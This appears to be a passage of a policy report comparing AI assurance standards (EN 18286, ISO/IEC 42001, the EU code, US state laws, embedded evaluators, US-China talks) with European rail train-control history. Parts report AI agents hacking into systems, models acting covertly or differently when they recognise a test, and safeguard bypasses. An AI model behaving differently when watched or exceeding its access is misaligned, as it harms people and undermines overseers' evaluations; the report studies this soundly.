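EN 18286 sets out how a company that provides AI systems should define, run and maintain a quality management system. According to CEN-CENELEC, it applies in every sector and covers governance, documentation and control of an AI system from design to retirement. The standard supports Article 17(1) of the AI Act, which lists 13 elements that a quality management system must have, including procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, record-keeping, and a division of responsibility among managers and staff.

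The standard's legal effect is narrower than its scope. The Commission's decision to cite it gives a presumption of conformity with only Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before putting a high-risk system on the market and to keep it up to date.

To follow EN 18286, the company that sells software for ranking job applicants might write down who may approve a change to the software, which tests must precede each release, where the training data comes from, and who reports a serious incident. If it does all this properly, the authorities must presume that its quality system is lawful.

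They need not presume that the software is accurate or fair. Suppose the company's tests show that the software ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. A good quality system should ensure that the company notices and records the result and assigns someone to deal with it. But EN 18286 does not specify how large a difference is acceptable. The company has to justify the difference itself under other articles of the Act, for which no harmonised standard had been cited by mid-October 2026.

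The company could also do all this without an outside check, because the AI Act lets providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The citation of EN 18286 therefore counts as an agreed text among the six milestones, but not as the first certified use.

EN 18286 applies to frontier developers only when they provide a high-risk system. Their general-purpose models fall under a separate chapter of the Act, which relies for now on a code of practice. Following EN 18286 shows that a company has organised its work in a particular way, not that a model is free of dangerous capabilities, behaves as its developer intends, or is safe in any other sense.

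The standard also fits awkwardly with the Commission's own checklist. Under one criterion, requirements should concern the product and its design, not the company and its competence. Article 17 is about the company, so the Commission must have applied that criterion loosely. The checklist was written for ordinary products, and some of the AI Act's requirements are not about properties of a product.

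### The standards still missing

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) is the Luxembourg government's public list of AI Act standards. In its July 2026 edition, EN 18286 was the only requested standard that CEN and CENELEC had published. The others were still under development. Draft standards carry the prefix "prEN".

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Document | Status in July 2026 |
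|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Under development |
| Quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Under development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Under development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Under development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Under development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Under development |
| Accuracy (computer vision) | 15 | prEN 18281 | Under development |
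| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Under development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published; cited in October |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Under development |

The Commission also asked for standards on robustness, meaning how well a system handles errors and unexpected inputs, but none of the European drafts on the list has "robustness" in its title. Accuracy is also only partly covered, because prEN 18281 deals with systems that interpret images. A matching standard for systems that process language, ISO/IEC 23282, was still under development at the international standards bodies.

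The same list shows 18 published documents and 35 in progress for JTC 21. These counts overstate the committee's progress, because several of the published documents are background reports and another sets out the skills a professional AI ethicist should have.

The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers how a company organises itself, while the standards on how to test a system were still drafts. Those drafts may well take longer to finish than EN 18286 did, because the checklist's requirement for reproducible tests is hardest to meet for the subjects they cover.

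### Moving the date of the law

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. They were due to apply a year later to AI in products that EU safety law already regulated, such as lifts and medical devices.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie these dates to the standards. According to the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), companies would have had to apply the rules only once the necessary standards and other support tools were in place. That would have spared companies from complying without guidance. It would also have made the start of a public law depend on a private committee's progress, giving companies in the committee that disliked the law a reason to work slowly.

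Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the rules for high-risk uses would have applied.

The regulation's preamble attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to the late standards and to member states' delays in setting up their national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Finishing the standards would therefore not have been enough to keep the original date.

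In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement mainly bought the EU time without fixing these problems. Her objection would stand even if every standard were ready. But if some requirements are hard to turn into standards because they are too vague or too demanding, extra time alone will not solve that either.

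The new dates leave little time for standards still in draft. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the opening of its Enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its Enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited before the rules apply on 2 December 2027, and companies would then have no time to adapt. Skipping the Formal Vote would save some time, but the Commission would still need to review the text, which took three months for EN 18286.

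For trains, the AI Act instead amended the railway interoperability directive, so the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future TSIs on safety components that use AI. The timeline for those components may therefore depend on whichever is slower, AI standardization or rail standardization.

### If the standards fail

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical requirements that it writes into EU law itself. It may do this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do not adequately protect fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also cite no suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect it to cite one within a reasonable time.

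Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements in the Official Journal, it has to repeal the common specifications that overlap with it.

The missed April 2025 deadline seemed to allow the Commission to adopt common specifications, but it has not done so. In February 2026 it said it was concerned about the delay but was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it does not give companies a presumption of conformity.

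The Commission had practical reasons to wait. About a dozen officials were enough to review the drafts, but writing a full set of specifications would take far more people with technical knowledge, many of whom already sit on JTC 21. The first railway TSIs, in 2002, included detailed specifications in their annexes, but people from the railways and their suppliers drafted them. The Commission could similarly use JTC 21's unfinished drafts as a starting point for common specifications if it could settle who owns the text. CEN and CENELEC hold the rights to what their experts contribute.

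## AI assurance rules across borders, 2023–2026

EN 18286 concerns an American or Chinese company only if the company sells a high-risk AI system in the EU. Some rules reach further, but most of them are voluntary. Between 2023 and 2026, standards bodies, governments and AI companies produced a worldwide standard for managing AI, a European code for general-purpose models, laws in three American states, and several agreements that let outsiders work inside frontier developers. None of these binds developers in both the United States and China.

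### A worldwide standard for managing AI

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023. ISO (2023) calls it the first management system standard for AI. Like EN 18286, it concerns how a company organises its work. The company plans how to handle the risks of its AI, carries out the plan, checks the results, corrects what went wrong, and starts again.

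ISO/IEC 42001 was written by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee of national standards bodies. The American standards institute ANSI provides its secretariat and China's national body is a member, so it is one of the few places where the two countries write AI rules together. ISO's project record gives a due date of 26 August 2023, so the standard was 114 days late. EN 18286 was more than 14 months late, but ISO had an easier task because it could reuse the structure of its existing standards for quality and information security, and its text did not have to match a law.

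ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a customer or contract requires it. A company that follows it can hire an accredited body to audit and certify its management system, as some frontier developers have done. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Certification is an outside check, but ISO says the standard covers how an organisation manages AI rather than the details of particular applications. As with EN 18286, following the standard does not show that a model is safe.

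CEN has since adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, and Slovenia published its edition in May 2026 (CEN, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). But because the Commission ruled it out for the AI Act, a company that sells recruitment software in Europe and Asia may need one set of documents for the certificate its Asian customers want and another for EN 18286. The two sets overlap a good deal, so the extra work should be modest.

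### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act required a code of practice for general-purpose models by 2 May 2025, for use until harmonised standards exist. Drafting began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024 and took a little over nine months. The Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline. By comparison, the standard EN 18286 took almost 41 months from order to legal effect.

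Part of the explanation is probably that independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts, while about a thousand participants could comment but not vote. The code is also less exact than a product standard should be. Developers following it must assess certain risks and justify their methods, but they choose many of the tests themselves.

The Act's duties bind every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, but signing the code is optional. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it some other way. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The list included no Chinese developers.

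The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers must write a safety framework, assess risks before release, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. The Commission supervises them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

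The Commission was relying on the companies to describe their own incidents. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the Commission can use its legal powers over the companies but depends on them for much of its information.

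### Government institutes and shared tests

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. In November 2024 an international network of institutes from nine countries and the EU held its first meeting in San Francisco. The countries, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

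The network's first joint exercise checked whether different institutes would get the same result from the same test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's openly available models, Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, command of several languages, and its tendency to invent answers to questions about a given text. They concluded that results could change with small differences in method or with the techniques operators use to run a model more cheaply. Two institutes could therefore report different scores for what they believed was the same model. In 2025 members ran further exercises in more languages and on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

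The railways' EMSET trials were comparable to the AI safety institutes' joint testing, but EMSET's engineers had a specification to test against, and the institutes have not agreed on one. The institutes share methods, but they have no common pass mark and place no obligation on developers. A poor result in one country does not keep a model off the market in another. In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes their work more accurately.

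### Three American states

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and California also protects whistleblowers.

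The first version of New York's bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, differed from California's law in its basic definitions. It identified large developers by how much they had spent on training, while California uses annual revenue above $500 million. It also defined a disaster as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, while California's threshold is more than 50. New York adopted the $500 million revenue test before its law took effect, but the deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, at 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

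Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and use them to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer, which is subject to all the rules, learns all this on 1 March 2027.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 4 March |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 March |
| EU code, for a death | 10 days | 11 March |
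| California | 15 days | 16 March |

California counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the European code treats the theft itself as a serious breach. If a theft harms nobody, this difference in definitions matters more than the reporting deadlines. California requires a report within 24 hours if the developer believes that people are in imminent danger.

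These reporting rules are national variants like those that grew up around ETCS, though so far much cheaper ones. A developer can meet every deadline by meeting the shortest, and can send much the same report to several authorities, whereas a locomotive running on two lines that need different software cannot satisfy both by following the stricter requirement. California has also left room for convergence, because its emergency services office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

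Different audits would be harder to reconcile. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, although California requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because there is no common standard for frontier safety, auditors will probably have to start from each company's own framework, so two companies could pass audits of quite different strictness.

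### A voluntary accord in Washington

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms.

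The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into systems, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had done so, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If auditors judge systems by what the designers intended, each company sets its own standard, and an auditor could pass a system that was designed to do something harmful.

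Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

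Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

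Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators on 15 October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

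In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

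Readers therefore know how much was redacted, which is better than removing material without telling them. They still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, because nobody outside the two organisations can check it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not work, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority is the most serious, because METR's presence depends on an agreement with the company it examines,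 whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to be in the building.

OpenAI gives outside assessors narrower access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for agreed scopes, a secure on-site environment, conflict-of-interest disclosures and rules on publication. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which are meant to reveal behaviour such as deception.

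NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the company appeared to be retreating from its earlier pledge. Apollo Research secured one term worth copying, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency".

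These evaluators see far more than a certification body would for ISO/IEC 42001. But each team agrees its own questions with the company instead of checking compliance with a common text. In rail, a notified body checks whether a train meets the TSI, and a second notified body should reach the same answer. METR and Apollo could both do excellent work without making it possible to tell whether OpenAI is safer than Anthropic.

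### What the United States and China put in writing

China and the United States began talking about AI through their trade officials. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week.

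China's list of results from the visit contains eight items, and the seventh concerns AI. As Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it, the two sides agreed to:

- establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November 2026;
- establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

That is the whole text on AI, and it doesn't mention standards, tests, audits or limits on any system. The two governments issued separate statements and could not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) concluded that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

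Some analysts still thought the modest steps worthwhile. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular working-level contact could do more than the personal diplomacy of two leaders to make relations durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The US-China incident channel needs more detail before anyone can use it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). California, New York and the EU have defined what counts as an incident and set deadlines for developers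 to report one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in several ways in the same interview. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, they need only be involved before the launch of a major military operation. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the first version would forbid this, and the second might allow it.

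A written text could settle which version the leaders meant, but none of the statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, the White House's written account of a November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi recorded their agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

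### The EU's search for a global agreement

The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. European officials hoped that a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies would make agreement easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

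Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safety, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which the open letter to EU leaders supports. A framework convention usually sets out principles first and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty of this kind for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it would have to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it contains no technical requirements that an assessor could check a model against.

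### Which milestones the world has reached

| Milestone | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Not reached; the United States and China have agreed to talk, not to commission a common text |
| Agreed text | Reached for management systems in December 2023; not reached for the safety of models |
| Binding date | Not reached |
| First certified use | Reached for management systems, under ISO/IEC 42001 |
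| Wide adoption | Cannot be dated, because a voluntary standard has no fixed group of developers in scope |
| Retirement of the old systems | Not reached |

ISO/IEC 42001 has reached its two milestones without a government mandate, and probably reached them early for that reason, since states did not have to accept limits on their companies and applying the standard was voluntary.

A standard that would bind every state hosting a frontier developer has not reached even the first milestone, a political request for someone to draft a plan. European train control reached it in December 1989, when ministers asked for a master plan for high-speed rail, which gave railways and manufacturers something to draft. The seventh item on China's list does not assign anyone to draft a plan for an AI standard.

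## Which causes of delay in rail also apply to AI

Work on a worldwide AI standard has not begun. The rail record can help forecast its pace only if the causes that delayed ERTMS would also delay an AI standard. Some of those causes came from the physical nature of railways, such as trains that stay in service for decades. Others could arise in any industry, such as companies having to pay for something that mostly benefits others. AI also faces obstacles that rail largely avoided.

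### Equipment that lasts for decades

Rail owners rarely replace working equipment early. The European Court of Auditors found that infrastructure managers plan their investments 30 to 50 years ahead. If owners replace equipment at a steady rate and every replacement meets the new standard, half of the equipment will comply after half of its useful life. For trains that last 30 years, that takes 15 years from the day the standard is ready. Owners can go faster only by retrofitting, which is expensive.

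Frontier developers update or replace their models within months. If a model stays in service for a year, the same arithmetic gives six months instead of 15 years. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also change it for all its customers at once, whereas Denmark had to fit ETCS to its trains one by one.

Some AI will nevertheless stay in use as long as the machine that contains it. In *Certifying AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, a talk on automated railways, Lauthier (2026) recommends freezing an AI model before a train uses it, so that it does not learn in service, and deciding in advance what would require a new certification. The operator then has a reason to leave a certified model unchanged for years.

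Developers also lose control of open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If a standard arrived in 2030, developers could not update copies downloaded in 2027. Most users would have moved on to better models by then, but someone who wanted a model with weak safeguards might keep an old one.

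Replacing old systems should cause little of the delay it caused in rail for models that frontier developers run themselves. Equipment lifetimes are getting shorter in rail too. EIM reports that mechanical interlockings lasted 80 years and relay interlockings 40 to 50, while electronic ones last 15 to 20.

### How many companies have to act

The EU made ERTMS harder to coordinate while engineers were still designing it. In 1991, the year the railways listed the functions of ETCS, the EU began a reform programme that separated railways from the state and track from train operations. Laperrouza and Finger use ERTMS to show how difficult it is to coordinate a standard in an industry divided this way. A single national railway could have weighed the cost of equipping its track against the benefit to its trains. After the reforms, those costs and benefits fell to different companies.

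AI is much more concentrated than rail. Three providers of general-purpose models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI. A small group can also agree on a text quickly. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed on the ten Dumfries House Principles about two months after talks began, LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. But those principles are too general for an assessor to check a model against, and a detailed text would take longer.

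Many more companies build products on these models, and their choices affect safety. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, adds its own instructions, data and tools to a model it did not train. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test format. Evidence about the underlying model therefore does not show whether the finished product is safe, so the software company needs its own evidence.

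A rule covering only the few largest developers could also miss some dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system trained on particular kinds of data might have dangerous capabilities in one area despite poor scores on general tests.

The small number of frontier developers should make adoption faster than in rail. Companies that build on their models are more like train operators, because there are many of them and each depends on a supplier it does not control.

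### One interface or several tests

ETCS needs identical interfaces on trains and track. If a balise sends a message in a format that a train's computer cannot read, the equipment on both sides is useless. EIM reports that a Eurostar train carries six to eight train protection systems because the countries it serves have not finished switching to ETCS.

AI assurance does not need countries to adopt matching systems, because a model can take a British test and then an American one without being changed. Each government can therefore begin on its own, and the first one benefits even if no others follow. A country that installed ETCS before its neighbours gained much less.

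Several tests still cost more than one, so developers would want each government to accept the others' results. That requires tests that measure the same thing. Suppose two authorities both require a model to refuse 90% of dangerous requests. One uses multiple-choice questions and records 94%, while the other has the model act as an agent and records 82%. The 12-point gap is within the range that *Safety Under Scaffolding* found. Neither authority has made a mistake, but the second has good reason to reject the first one's certificate. National variants caused the same problem for rail certificates.

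Governments could agree on how to test AI without agreeing on what to require. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) notes that some jurisdictions might make mature evaluations mandatory while others leave them voluntary. Rail could not work this way, because if the balise format were voluntary, some trains would be unable to read the balises on the track.

AI agents that deal with one another are an exception. If one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another's sales agent, each needs to know whom the other represents and what it may agree to. Trout and colleagues say that current protocols work within an organisation but do not verify identity between organisations on the open web. They compare this to the early internet, before common protocols made connections secure. A safety standard for such agents would need a shared interface and could run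 into the same difficulties as ETCS.

### Whether the companies that pay also benefit

ERFA, the rail freight association, complained in 2017 that train operators would bear the costs of ERTMS but get very little of the benefit. AI developers are in a similar position when they pay for tests that mainly protect other people. Brundage and colleagues expect that even large companies that can afford the most demanding audits might find them too burdensome.

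Customers could give AI developers an incentive to adopt safety standards. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. A certificate they trusted would help a developer sell its product. EU law adds another incentive, because following a harmonised standard makes it easier to show that a high-risk system may be sold in the EU.

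Liability gives a weaker incentive, at least in the United States. According to Trout and colleagues, a certificate would almost never decide a negligence case there by itself. Courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. A $2 million audit that lowered the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point would prevent an expected loss of $5 million, so a company that skipped it would look careless. But this calculation requires probabilities that nobody knows for the worst AI accidents. Trout and colleagues also expect American courts to rely on the free risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, rather than on ISO/IEC 42001.

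American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electricity. In 1995 the laboratory investigated devices that cut the power when a faulty wire starts to arc. It issued a standard for them in late 1996, and the national electrical code required them in 1999. That took about four years, far less than train control, but an electrician can install the device in one building without any changes to other buildings.

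For now, insurers are mostly retreating from AI. Trout and colleagues found that most of the risk from AI agents sits in existing policies that do not mention AI, so nobody has priced that risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build an American market for AI insurance. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to offer a discount to a company that passes an audit.

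The largest accidents are the hardest to insure. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown. The developer would pay only a small part of that, and it cannot lose more than it owns. The incentives to prevent everyday errors, which lose customers, are therefore better in AI than in rail, but the incentives to prevent catastrophes are probably worse.

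### Measuring whether a model is safe

Engineers can calculate a train's braking distance from its speed and deceleration, then check the result with a test run. No agreed test shows that a general-purpose model is safe. The Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls AI evaluation an immature field and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

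One cause of delay is the number of tests needed to show that failures are rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* test conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a million produces a dangerous answer, a tester therefore needs about three million conversations without one.

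The ETCS safety target is also too strict to test directly, but railway engineers can work out the whole system's failure rate from what they know about its parts. AI developers have no comparable method for a large model. Testing also gives less reassurance for AI than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that test conversations resemble real ones, and attackers look for ones that don't. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

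Testers also leave out important subjects. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered the capabilities most relevant to losing control of AI, including evading human oversight and self-replication. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. A standards committee would have to agree on what "safe" means before choosing a pass mark.

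#### Models that recognise a test

A brake works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The newest model tested from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score overall, is no longer Anthropic's latest model, so current models may well be better at this.

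Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results do not show how often a model wonders about this unprompted or acts on its suspicion. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being in a test, and less often when researchers added such reasoning.
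- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work on open-weight models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers.
- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it did not.

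In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It poured the liquid anyway because it thought the testers wanted the task done. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore distort a result in either direction, which makes it hard to correct for. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research found so many signs of test awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

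#### Ways around the problem

Testing methods are improving. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking the openings of real conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, having the new model write the next reply, and checking the result. The test resembles real use because it starts from real conversations. The method is hardest to apply when a model uses tools, since the tester has to rebuild the files or websites as they were at the time of the original conversation.

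A regulator can also limit what a system can do, so safety does not depend on the AI. Lauthier suggests giving AI an advisory role under a conventional, certified control system. For example, an AI driving assistant might recommend a speed, while ETCS applies the brakes if the train goes too fast. This works for trains because the dangerous outcome is easy to define. A general-purpose model can do harm in too many ways for one simple device to block them all.

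Assurance can begin with what assessors can check now, as EN 18286 does with quality management. Certifying the safety of the models themselves would need a measurement science that does not yet exist. This is the strongest reason to expect that AI standards will take longer to agree on than rail standards did.

### Standards that change too slowly for AI

The train control specifications changed every two years on average, but AI capabilities change much faster. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold in two years, and more than a thousandfold in the 41 months between the EU's first request for AI standards and the first citation.

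Rules can go out of date before they take effect. Some apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this threshold is becoming less useful. Developers can now improve a model without further training by having it compute for longer when it answers, so a model can become more capable while staying below the threshold.

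People who think formal standards are too slow want different things. *Position* (2026), which favours standards for AI governance, describes critics who fear that rigid rules will hold back innovation, protect established companies and handicap any country that adopts them first. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports standards but calls the formal process "notoriously slow". Its example is the internet, whose protocols developed through quick, open revision and overtook OSI, a more rigid set of networking standards. It argues that the largest companies' own practices will become the standard if the standards bodies cannot speed up.

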